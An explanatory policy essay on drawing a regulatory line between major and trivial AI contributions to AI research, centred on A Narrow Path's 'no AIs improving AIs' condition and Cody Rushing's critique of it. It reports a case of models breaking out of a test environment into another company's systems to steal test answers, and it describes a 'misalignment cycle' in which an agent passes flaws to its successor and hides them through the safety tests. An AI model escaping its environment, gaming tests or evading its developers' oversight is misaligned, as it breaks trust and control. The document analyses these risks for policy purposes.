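# Separating major from trivial AI contributions to AI research: how a regulatory line could be drawn

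## Why a regulator would want a line inside AI research

AI research and development is the work of making AI models better: writing research code, preparing data, running experiments, training models, evaluating them and choosing what to try next. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI systems now do a large part of it at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Some policy proposals would limit this use of AI. Most of them would allow trivial help, such as correcting a typo, and restrict more significant help, so they need a line between the two within ordinary research work.

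### What AI does at each stage

Researchers build an AI model by writing programs that define it, feed it text or images and adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, mainly through agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Their reliability varies greatly by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure was 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

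AI makes and sorts data too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes AI systems that generate and filter the text for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of writing. AI systems also supply the reward signal in post-training, the later phase that shapes how the model behaves. This signal is a score that training uses to strengthen some answers and weaken others, so whatever produces it has considerable influence over the finished model.

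An experiment usually means changing one thing, training a small model and measuring the difference. AI agents do this best when someone has already set the goal. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it is not a measure of the speed-up in real training.

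Large training runs use many chips for long periods and fail in awkward ways. OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring such runs and 35% for launching them. Agents can handle more of the process on small models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports on PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI system must improve an existing open model by training it further. An agent system called Locus, built on Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025. AI agents have also taken over some of the evaluation of the finished model. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents generate test data and test environments, and summarise and filter the findings before people look at them.

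People have mostly kept control over the direction of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by research phase and found that high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026); people still set priorities, judged results and decided what to deploy. Anthropic has reported that Claude leads about a quarter of its research work but works fully autonomously in none of the work the company measured, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding covers only disclosed systems, and the companies decide what to publish.

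### Recursive self-improvement, loosely and strictly

The idea behind the worry dates to at least 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) traces this history. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use in two senses, one much broader than the other.

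OpenAI uses a loose definition, "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Anthropic uses a strict one, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The process is well under way by the loose definition but, as Anthropic states, has not started by the strict one.

Nearly everything a regulator might care about falls between the loose and strict senses of recursive self-improvement. A ban in the loose sense, in which AI accelerates the development of AI, would cover almost everything. It would even cover a researcher asking an assistant to find a bug in a training script, because that lets the researcher finish a little earlier and the next model arrive a little earlier. A ban in the strict sense, which requires full autonomy, would forbid nothing today. It could continue to forbid nothing indefinitely, since a company could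 keep one employee choosing between agents' proposals and truthfully deny that its system was fully autonomous. OpenAI already uses both senses. It wants AI companies to be legally required to report signs of recursive self-improvement, but adds that its own reporting does not mean it intends to pursue "full" self-improvement.

Self-improvement in either sense also does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, meaning an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Much depends on how long each model takes to build the next. If it always takes one year, only ten generations fit into a decade, however large the improvements. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years, so on paper an unlimited number of generations fits into that span. Forethought's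 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time while the length of the cycle stays fixed, but it can if the cycle shrinks towards zero. No real cycle shrinks that far, because training takes time on physical chips, but a much shorter cycle would still be a serious matter.

Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, and these diminishing returns counteract the speedup from automating research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models both effects. In the model, automation can offset diminishing returns through two channels: advances in one research sector raise productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive only under particular conditions.

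### Three dangers, and the doubts about them

Speed is the danger that people mention most. The release of Claude Mythos brought a marked jump in what AI could do in cybersecurity, and the Washington think tank IFP imagines jumps of that size arriving every week or every day. Defenders might not have enough time to repair software or prepare countermeasures against an engineered virus. Governments are slower still. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that haste could produce rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

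The acceleration is much less certain than the automation. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking shows a steeper trend since the Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did not resolve the question for the public, although METR was an outside evaluator with unusual access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

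IFP also raises the possibility that full automation would only sustain the present rate of progress. If each advance demands more research effort than the last, keeping up that rate might take a vast supply of AI labour. Progress could also slow if computing power or data runs short, or if skills learned on checkable problems, such as mathematics, don't carry over to messier work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not settle the disagreement among experts, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. A regulator who wants proof that an explosion is or isn't coming may therefore have to wait a long time.

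The second danger is that people lose oversight of the research, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can weaken both. Agents produce code and results faster than anyone can read them. Researchers who stop doing the detailed work may lose the familiarity they need to notice an error. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people in a position to object to a dangerous project. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies cope with the volume by having AI systems check other AI systems, so people see only a small, filtered part of what happened.

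Chan and colleagues also make a decent case for the other side. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which no human workforce would accept. Researchers freed from routine work can spend the time on checking. They compare the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which let people build more complex software that still did roughly what they intended. But the comparison depends on the lower layer being reliable. Compilers, the programs that translate those languages into machine instructions, rarely make mistakes, while agents often do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), which covers OpenAI's November figures, notes that work which looks finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct.

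The remaining danger is that flaws can pass from one model to the next. A system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent helps prepare the training data or reward signal for its successor, and the successor acquires the flaw. If the agent also helps run the safety tests, the developers may never find out. The successor, which is more capable, then helps build the next model.

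In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The episode is good evidence that models under development can misbehave badly, but it is not evidence that they pass the misbehaviour on to their successors. IFP considers the scenario of a harmful model in charge of its successors the more speculative part of the risk. Anthropic thinks rare faults might compound over generations of models, but that well-aligned models might also find safety methods that people have missed.

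If the cycle is real, though, a line based only on how much AI contributes could miss a serious flaw. Speed depends on how much AI adds to the whole research effort, but a flaw could travel through a few lines of code in the reward signal, which would count as trivial by any measure of volume.

### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent call for action was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of frontier developers published on 28 July 2026. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 eventually signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that competition keeps any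 company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at the time, as Nolan makes clear, although the headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, suggested they did. The confusion is understandable, because "pace" can mean almost anything and the signatories' comments pointed in several directions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted coordination to slow the race. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping altogether. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*,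 supported the statement and thought its vagueness about the risks was deliberate and right, since it let people with different views sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, called it softpedalling.

The signatories did not define "automated AI development", say at what level of automation pacing should begin, or say who would decide, all of which a regulator would need to know. IFP observes that they also gave no specific justification for their main claims, and asks which research activities a rule should cover, such as those above a certain speed or those aimed at particular capabilities.

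### Between a total ban and none

A ban on all AI help in AI research would be easy to write, but it would take away tools that programmers everywhere regard as normal. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and the coding agents inside frontier developers are often closely related to products on general sale. Under a total ban, a programmer at a bank could use an assistant that an AI researcher could not. When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. They work for a company that sells such agents, but even if they greatly overstate the agents' value, the loss would be large. Safety researchers would also lose their tools, including those that help people oversee AI.

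Permitting everything imposes no burden at first, but it doesn't reduce the dangers. Voluntary restraint is a weak substitute for regulation, because a company that holds back alone mostly gives its place to a competitor. Anthropic makes this point about a pause by a single developer. Most proposals therefore fall between permitting everything and banning everything. "A Narrow Path", a plan from 2024, would forbid AI a "major role" in improving AI. IFP would set thresholds for the riskiest research activities and steer resources away from them.

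Any such rule has to define which AI systems it covers, which research it covers, and how much AI involvement is too much. A frontier agent is an obvious candidate for coverage, but a rule written with chatbots in mind would miss some specialised systems. In 2022 researchers used one to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up most of the computing time in training. The research covered would certainly include training the next frontier model, and less certainly safety testing, chip design or a student's experiment on a small open model. An inspector would have to apply the limit on involvement to a researcher who has four or more agents running at once, some fixing typos and some deciding how the next experiment should go.

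## The proposed ban on a "major role" and the first objection to it

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), tried to draw a line of this kind in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) sets out a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The citation uses the names from the plan's announcement on a forum for AI safety research. Andrea Miotti, the lead author, directs ControlAI.

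Under the plan, countries would first set up laws and institutions that prevent the development of AI nobody can control. They would then create international bodies to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws, and only afterwards work on the science of building powerful AI safely. The ban on AI improving AI belongs to the first phase, which the authors wanted governments to carry out immediately.

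"No AIs improving AIs" is one of four safety conditions in that phase. The other three forbid AIs that can break out of their environment, forbid "unbounded" AIs (roughly, ones whose abilities their developers cannot vouch for in advance), and require AIs' general intelligence to stay below the superhuman level. An inspector could in principle check these three by testing a finished system, but would have to know how people had done the work to check whether AI helped to improve AI.

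The proposed ban had two purposes. The first was to prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion" by keeping the feedback loop of AIs improving AIs "slow and supervisable". The second was to stop a "motivated actor" from using AI to get around the other limits. For example, if a government capped the computing power used to train a model, a company's AI might find a training method that achieved the same result with a tenth of the computing power. The company could then stay under the cap and still build the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

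### What the clause allows and forbids

The condition prohibits any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". This is narrower than its title, which read alone would rule out any AI help. For example, an AI may write "trivial functions" (named blocks of code that each do one job), and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot may correct typos. A language model may not, for example, train itself by optimising its own parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

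The forbidden example looks clear until one asks what the model would be doing. In ordinary training, a short program repeats the same calculation a great many times:

new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate × gradient)

The gradient shows, for each parameter, how much the model's error would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The learning rate sets the size of the step. People wrote this procedure decades ago, and it doesn't require a language model, so the example must mean something more than ordinary training. Perhaps the model launches and supervises a training run on a copy of itself, or perhaps it supplies the text or the reward signal for that run by writing the data or scoring its own answers. AI systems at frontier developers already do both kinds of work, so a broad reading would forbid much normal post-training, while companies could easily get around a narrow one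 by doing the work in another form.

Either way, the examples cover only the extremes, a corrected typo and a model that trains itself. They give little help in classifying most of an AI researcher's work, including debugging, data filtering and experiment design, which falls somewhere in between.

David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan with Miotti in November 2024, adds a qualification in his summary of it on dw2 (2025), the blog that carries *The Oligarch Control Problem*. He writes that the plan prohibits AIs that improve other AIs "(at machine speed)". The words in brackets suggest a test based on speed instead of the size of the AI's contribution. An assistant that waits for an engineer to read and accept each change works at human speed, however much code it writes, while an agent that edits, trains and edits again overnight works at machine speed. A speed test fits the plan's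 stated aim of a slow and supervisable loop better than "major role" does, since the size of a contribution doesn't determine its speed.

Wood also explains why a plan like this needs an exception for harmless work. He thinks it would be much harder to persuade governments to pause every platform-level improvement in AI. Countries would join an agreement partly because they expected existing kinds of AI to keep getting better at delivering energy, medicine and other benefits, and a pause on all improvement would destroy that expectation. He calls the plan's list of specific prohibitions as good a starting point as any he has seen.

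### Rushing's objection

Cody Rushing published a short critique dated 6 October 2024, the day before the forum announcement. According to *Cody Rushing*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he works on AI security at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. He thanked the authors for attempting a plan and found most of the plan's other conditions reasonable. He wrote that a strong counterargument to his objection would not greatly surprise him.

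He first asked what the ban adds to the other three conditions. If those already deal with AIs that escape or grow too capable, the ban is justified only by the dangers they miss. He found two such dangers. A developer might accidentally produce a dangerous model through a sudden explosion in capabilities, or a malicious developer might use AI to build one faster. He called the importance and likelihood of the accidental explosion fairly controversial, and thought other measures would deal better with malicious developers.

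This is the most dated part of the argument. In 2024 a policymaker could treat automated AI research as a remote prospect, whereas the July 2026 letter treats it as possibly close. Whether automation will produce an explosion is still disputed, so Rushing's word "controversial" is still fair. But controversy about a danger is a weak reason to leave it out of a plan based on the assumption that the danger is real.

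Rushing then turned to where the line should be drawn, using a hyperparameter-search function as his example. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate in the formula above or the batch size, which is how many pieces of text the model processes before each adjustment. Researchers rarely know the best values in advance, so a hyperparameter-search function trains the model repeatedly with different settings and records which work best. With five learning rates and four batch sizes, the function can try all 20 combinations while the researcher does something else. Rushing had in mind a version for wandb, a popular tool for tracking experiments.

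He would call this a trivial function. It is short, the method is standard, and many programmers could write it from memory. Yet its whole purpose is to find a better-performing model, so there is a decent case for forbidding it, even though a test based on length would permit it. The plan's examples support permitting it, since they allow trivial functions, but they do not show what makes a function trivial.

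His next case is code that a person could have written but AI writes faster. Many programmers let an assistant draft a function and then edit the draft, though they could often have written it themselves. Rushing asked how fast the drafting must become before the help counts as major. If saved time never counts, a company could use AI to make its researchers several times more productive without breaking the rule, provided that they could eventually have done all the work themselves. But a rule that always counted saved time would forbid ordinary autocompletion.

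He also expected companies to resist the ban as hard as they could, because it interferes with research, their main function. Companies resist plenty of good rules too, but their resistance matters here because the boundary is vague. The company does the work, keeps the records and tells the inspector what its AI did, so it could describe nearly anything as assistance. It would have much to gain from doing so, given how highly OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents.

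Rushing concluded that the boundary between major and minor contributions would probably be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. He recommended dropping the condition and preferred plans with a moderate "safety tax", the extra burden a developer takes on to be careful. He suggested replacing the condition with something built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if its model tried to defeat them.

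His examples show that "major" and "trivial" are too vague to apply as they stand, but not that every definition must fail, because he didn't work through any alternatives. His conclusion is a forecast of what would happen once lawyers, companies and regulators had fought over the wording, and it needs evidence from rules that people have tried to enforce. The choice between "too strict" and "too weak" also leaves out the possibility that one rule could be both. It could forbid a harmless search function and permit a three-line change to the reward signal that passed a flaw on to the next model.

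### The reply about "found systems"

Rushing repeated his complaint in the comments under the forum announcement, and ControlAI asked whether he still thought the condition too onerous after reading the policy that would enforce it. That policy applies only to "found systems", which are AI systems that people obtain by mathematical optimisation, and not to AI or other code that people write themselves. Its authors think this greatly reduces the burden, because the ban then covers a very small subset of AI activities and spares most innocuous software.

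The definition excludes many tools that programmers rely on and that a careless ban on automated help could catch. Compilers routinely make AI code faster, and conventional spell-checkers correct typos by looking words up in a list. People wrote the instructions for both, so neither is a found system. The definition also doesn't mention chatbots or language models, so it would cover specialised systems such as the matrix-multiplication system from 2022.

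Rushing asked whether the definition would cover nearly every useful AI system of the day, since ChatGPT runs on parameters that its developer found by gradient descent, the procedure in the formula above. If so, he thought the ban was still fairly onerous.

He was right about the scope. Almost all modern AI models, including the ones inside coding assistants, are found systems. The definition therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether an assistant may write a search function. The assistant is a found system and the work improves AI, so the answer still depends on whether the role is major.

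The claim that the ban affects only a small subset of activities can also be true when measured against everything people do with AI. The policy covers found systems only when they help to improve AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe or a tax explanation would notice no difference, and neither would a bank whose programmers use it to maintain payment software. But within the AI industry, the ban covers most of the tools people now use to write code.

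So the two sides were partly addressing different questions. ControlAI had explained which tools the rule covers, while Rushing mainly asked how much those tools may do. Under the definition, the search function's treatment also depends on who wrote it. If a person writes it, it is ordinary human-written software and may run thousands of training experiments without counting as a found system. But if a language model writes the same 20 lines, a found system has contributed to the research, even though the code and its effect on the next model are identical.

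Classification is harder when a language model writes a larger program that then does the improving. The program is not a found system in the usual sense, because nobody obtained it by adjusting parameters, but no person wrote it either. A regulator could treat everything such a program does as a contribution by the model that wrote it. That would cover these programs, but it would require tracing the origin of every script in a company's codebase at a time when AI writes most of them.

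Rushing wanted a cheaper plan, but critics who wanted a stricter one also found the existing definitions inadequate. In June 2025 Apart Research ran an event at which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* contains a summary of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six of the plan's policies, beginning by correcting vague definitions. Giftson judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound and recommended a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.

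### Why "major" resists definition

Part of the difficulty is that AI help varies by degree. An assistant can complete a variable name, then the line, the function, and the file, and then write the script that runs the whole experiment. Each step is only a little larger than the one before, and nothing in the work itself shows where help becomes major.

Lawmakers often pick a number where there is no natural break, as with speed limits and the age of majority. Some cases near the number come out badly, but everyone knows where it is. The same approach could work for AI contributions if there were a scale for measuring them. Even then, the rule would have to specify whether contributions are counted separately or together. If an inspector judges each one separately, an agent could make 1,000 permitted changes that together redesign the training process. If the inspector adds them up, a long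 enough series of typo fixes might eventually break the law, unless the rule gives such fixes no weight.

A number would not help, though, until the regulator had decided what to count, because people use "major" in several senses. It can refer to size, as when AI writes most of a program; to effect, as when a small correction makes a failed training run succeed; or to independence, as when AI decides what to do next without asking anyone. These often go together in human work, where the person with the most responsibility tends to do a large and important share, but AI work can easily have one without the others. A model might write 10,000 lines of routine test code under close instruction, which is major in size and minor in independence. Another might suggest, in one sentence, an experiment that changes the direction of a project.

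The plan doesn't make clear which sense of "a major role" is meant. The concern about an intelligence explosion points towards effect, since a loop is dangerous if it speeds up progress. The desire for a process that people can supervise points towards independence. The permitted examples point mostly towards size, because a typo and a trivial function are both small. A regulator who used all three senses would have to decide whether a contribution is major if it meets any one of them, which would make the rule strict, or only if it meets all three, which would make it loose.

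Examples also become outdated. When the authors mentioned Copilot in 2024, many readers would have pictured a tool that suggests the next few lines of code. The name now also covers an agent that can take on a whole programming task, so permission to use "Copilot" would allow far more than it once did. The authors largely avoid this problem by permitting Copilot only for correcting typos, but they set no similar limit on "trivial functions." Programmers tend to call a task trivial when they can get it done without much thought, and better tools bring more tasks into that category.

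If "trivial" means whatever AI does routinely, the exception will grow with each generation of models and will be widest when the danger is greatest. If it keeps its 2024 meaning, the rule will differ more from normal practice every year, and companies will have a stronger case that it is unworkable. A regulator could base the rule on lasting properties of the work or schedule reviews of the examples, though reviews will only help if they keep up with the improvement in agents.

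### The same problem in open-source software

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer changes to, have had to draft similar distinctions because AI lets strangers submit many more changes for volunteers to review. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, asks contributors to label submissions with "substantial" AI-generated content. A proposed policy for the programming language Rust tries to define which uses of AI are trivial. Contributors to QGIS, a mapping program, have debated how to treat autocompletion.

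These rules aim to protect reviewers' time, the quality of the code and clarity about who is responsible for it. They don't address whether AI is speeding up its own development. A project can therefore sensibly accept a brilliant contribution from an AI model as long as a person takes responsibility for it, even though this is exactly the kind of contribution that would be a concern under *A Narrow Path*.

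Even so, the comparison is useful for drafting. "Substantial" is about as vague as "major", but that vagueness is acceptable in a labeling rule and not in a ban. A contributor who is unsure can add the label and lose very little, whereas an AI company that is unsure whether an experiment is legal must either abandon it or risk a penalty. The debate over autocompletion also shows that a rule that doesn't exempt the smallest kinds of help can cover nearly every programmer, because modern code editors offer such help by default.

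### Five examples to test a line against

Any proposed line should give a usable answer for ordinary research work. Readers can compare proposals by applying them to five examples, which range from a correction nobody would want to regulate to work that looks a lot like research.

In example (a), an AI assistant fixes a typo in the word "learning" in a message that a training program prints. The message doesn't affect the model. A typo in the code that does the training would be more serious, since one missing zero in the learning rate can ruin a training run.

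Example (b) is Rushing's hyperparameter-search function. A researcher chooses which settings to vary and over what range, asks an assistant for code that tries 20 combinations, then reads the code and runs it. The assistant writes every line, but the code is short and the method is well known.

In example (c), an AI model finds a bug in training code. Suppose a program splits a batch of text into two parts because the batch does not fit into a chip's memory. One part has 900 words with an average error of 2, and the other has 100 words with an average error of 4. The correct average is (900 × 2 + 100 × 4) ÷ 1,000, or 2.2. The program instead averages the two averages and gets 3, so each word in the short part counts nine times as much as a word in the long part. The model points out the bug, and a person fixes it by changing one line. The fix might make no noticeable difference, or it might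 improve every model the team trains from then on, depending on how uneven the parts usually are.

Example (d) is a faster kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one basic operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A training run uses the kernel an enormous number of times. An AI agent tries many versions and keeps the fastest one that still gives correct answers. If the operation took up 30% of the training time and the new version is twice as fast, the whole run takes 15% less time. The agent has made no decision about what the model should learn or how the company should test it. The new code may be hard for a person to follow, even though automatic tests can compare its answers with those of the old version.

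In example (e), an agent designs and runs its own experiments. A researcher asks it to reduce the error of a small language model, gives it a fixed amount of computing power and leaves it to run overnight. The agent reads the earlier results, decides on a change to the model's design, edits the code, trains the model and uses the outcome to choose the next change. By morning it has run 60 experiments and recommends three changes. The researcher reads a summary and decides whether to try the changes in a larger training run. This is the closest of the five examples to the forbidden case in *A Narrow Path*, but the agent is not training itself, and a person set the goal and will decide what to do with the results.

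## Drawing the line by how much AI produces

The simplest way to define a major role is by quantity. For example, a legislature could cap AI's share of a company's code at 25%, or allow at most one hour of AI work per hour of researchers' work. Companies already keep many of the records needed to enforce such a cap, and inspectors would not have to judge how important any piece of work was.

### What the companies count

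Programmers usually work on a copy of a program and merge their changes into the shared version when they are ready. Anthropic measures AI-written code as a fraction of the merged lines:

AI share = merged lines that the company attributes to Claude ÷ all merged lines

In January 2025, just before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. By May 2026 Anthropic put it above 80%, and Pistillo and colleagues report that it was above 90% in November 2026.

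A line counts here as "written by Claude" if Anthropic's tracking software traced it to Claude. An engineer typically directed and reviewed the work. People did not type all the remaining lines, because the software misses some of Claude's and conventional programs generate others. If a company merges 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 800, a conventional tool generated 120 and people typed 80, Claude's share is 80% of all the lines but 91% of those that Claude or a person wrote. Anthropic's 80% figure leaves out scripts and experimental code. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more with these included.

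Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, but "new code" may not mean the same thing as Anthropic's merged lines. They also note that people and AI often write different parts of the same output, so companies may need new systems to track who wrote what. The maker of the code editor Cursor has proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code.

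OpenAI publishes a labour ratio instead. It adds up the time its agents spend running, divides by eight hours to get "agent-workdays", and compares the result with human labour. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. In these figures, "researcher" includes some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

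By November the published figure had risen to 5.7, but accounts differ on what it measures. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as 5.7 workdays of agent effort per workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. Agents run at weekends, so if researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day. A legal cap would have to specify which measure it uses, because the choice could determine whether a company near the limit exceeds it.

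An agent-workday is also not equivalent to a day of human work. The August figure measures running time, though Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three additional researchers. An agent that spends eight hours on a task and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The total also depends on whether idle time is counted. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company that counted open sessions could report five times as many agent-hours as one that counted only active work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes OpenAI's unit as eight hours of continuous running, which suggests that OpenAI excludes waiting time.

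The line could also be based on spending per researcher. OpenAI values the computing its researchers use to run agents at the prices it charges customers. For the median researcher, this came to more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000 over the same period. Because these figures are based on list prices rather than OpenAI's actual costs, halving the prices would halve the reported spending even if the agents did the same work.

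A regulator could also look at the whole research budget and ask how much goes to machines:

capital share = spending on computing ÷ total spending on AI research and development

A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else has a capital share of 80%. That share could rise because AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise, to 89%, if the company doubled its computing budget to train a larger model while its researchers worked as before.

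### Fourteen possible metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to track the automation of AI research, its effect on AI progress, and people's ability to oversee the research. They recommend that companies and outside research groups start collecting these metrics, with government support. The proposal would not require anyone to report anything, but they want governments to develop confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. The table lists what each metric would show and who could supply it.

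| Metric | What it would show | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could automate the work | Companies |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Companies and outside researchers |
| 3. Staged sabotage of research | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to cause harm | Companies |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the models need | Companies and outside evaluators |
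| 5. Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing | Companies, perhaps as an industry total |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use | Which teams feel they gain most | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| 7. Surveys on high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes major choices | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| 8. Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing the work to directing and checking AI | Companies, with outsiders' tracking software |
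| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Whether review is keeping up | Companies |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the work | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| 12. Division of computing power between activities | Whether more goes to running AI internally | Companies, in confidence to governments; outsiders can estimate it |
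| 13. Capital share | Whether spending is moving from people to computing | Companies, in confidence to governments |
| 14. Lists of AI permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Companies |

The share of AI-written code is not on the list. The nearest equivalents are researchers' time, headcount, the division of computing power and the capital share, and each can mislead. Headcount is easy to obtain, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each person can accomplish more with AI. A company might therefore hire more researchers while automating more of their work, and a regulator watching headcount would wrongly conclude that automation was declining. Staff surveys can also miss automation, because once AI takes over a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

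The authors therefore want several metrics read together. For example, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions would worry them more if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. Reading them together is sensible for someone trying to understand a company, but a cap needs one number and a limit on it.

Anthropic has since published some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people and monitoring systems oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, and the share was about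 12% within the research that AI was driving. A count of agents or lines of code would not separate safety research from other research, so a cap on either count would restrict safety research too.

### Ten lines that matter and ten that don't

Suppose Claude writes two ten-line changes. One adds the time remaining to the message that a training program prints every few minutes. The other corrects the averaging bug in example (c) by totaling the errors and the words across every part of the batch, then dividing once. The bug distorts the average error, which is the number that training works by reducing.

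Each change adds ten lines to Claude's total, which is 0.001% of the code merged that month if the company merges a million lines. Counting only training code doesn't distinguish the two changes, because both are in the training program. Weighting lines by difficulty doesn't either, because the correction is easy to write once somebody has noticed the problem.

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, a switch meant to help programmers trace faults, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Changing a flag usually takes about one line of code, so the contribution would barely raise AI's share of the code,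 even though the fault was stopping a great deal of training.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. This contribution was valuable and far larger by volume than the debugging flag, but its direct result was a more reliable service, so a regulator worried about AI building better AI would have less reason to care about it.

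A further problem is that an AI can make code faster by removing some of it. In Anthropic's test of how far Claude can speed up a small training program, the length of the new code is irrelevant. An agent that deletes a slow, unnecessary step improves the program without writing anything.

OpenAI has reported a gain in the software that runs its finished models. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the full cost of serving models by 20%. OpenAI could then serve 25% more on the same budget (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Although serving is separate from training, research agents need such software to run, so cheaper serving can pay for more research. The word "helped" leaves the model's share of the work unclear, and a count of the lines it wrote would not clarify it.

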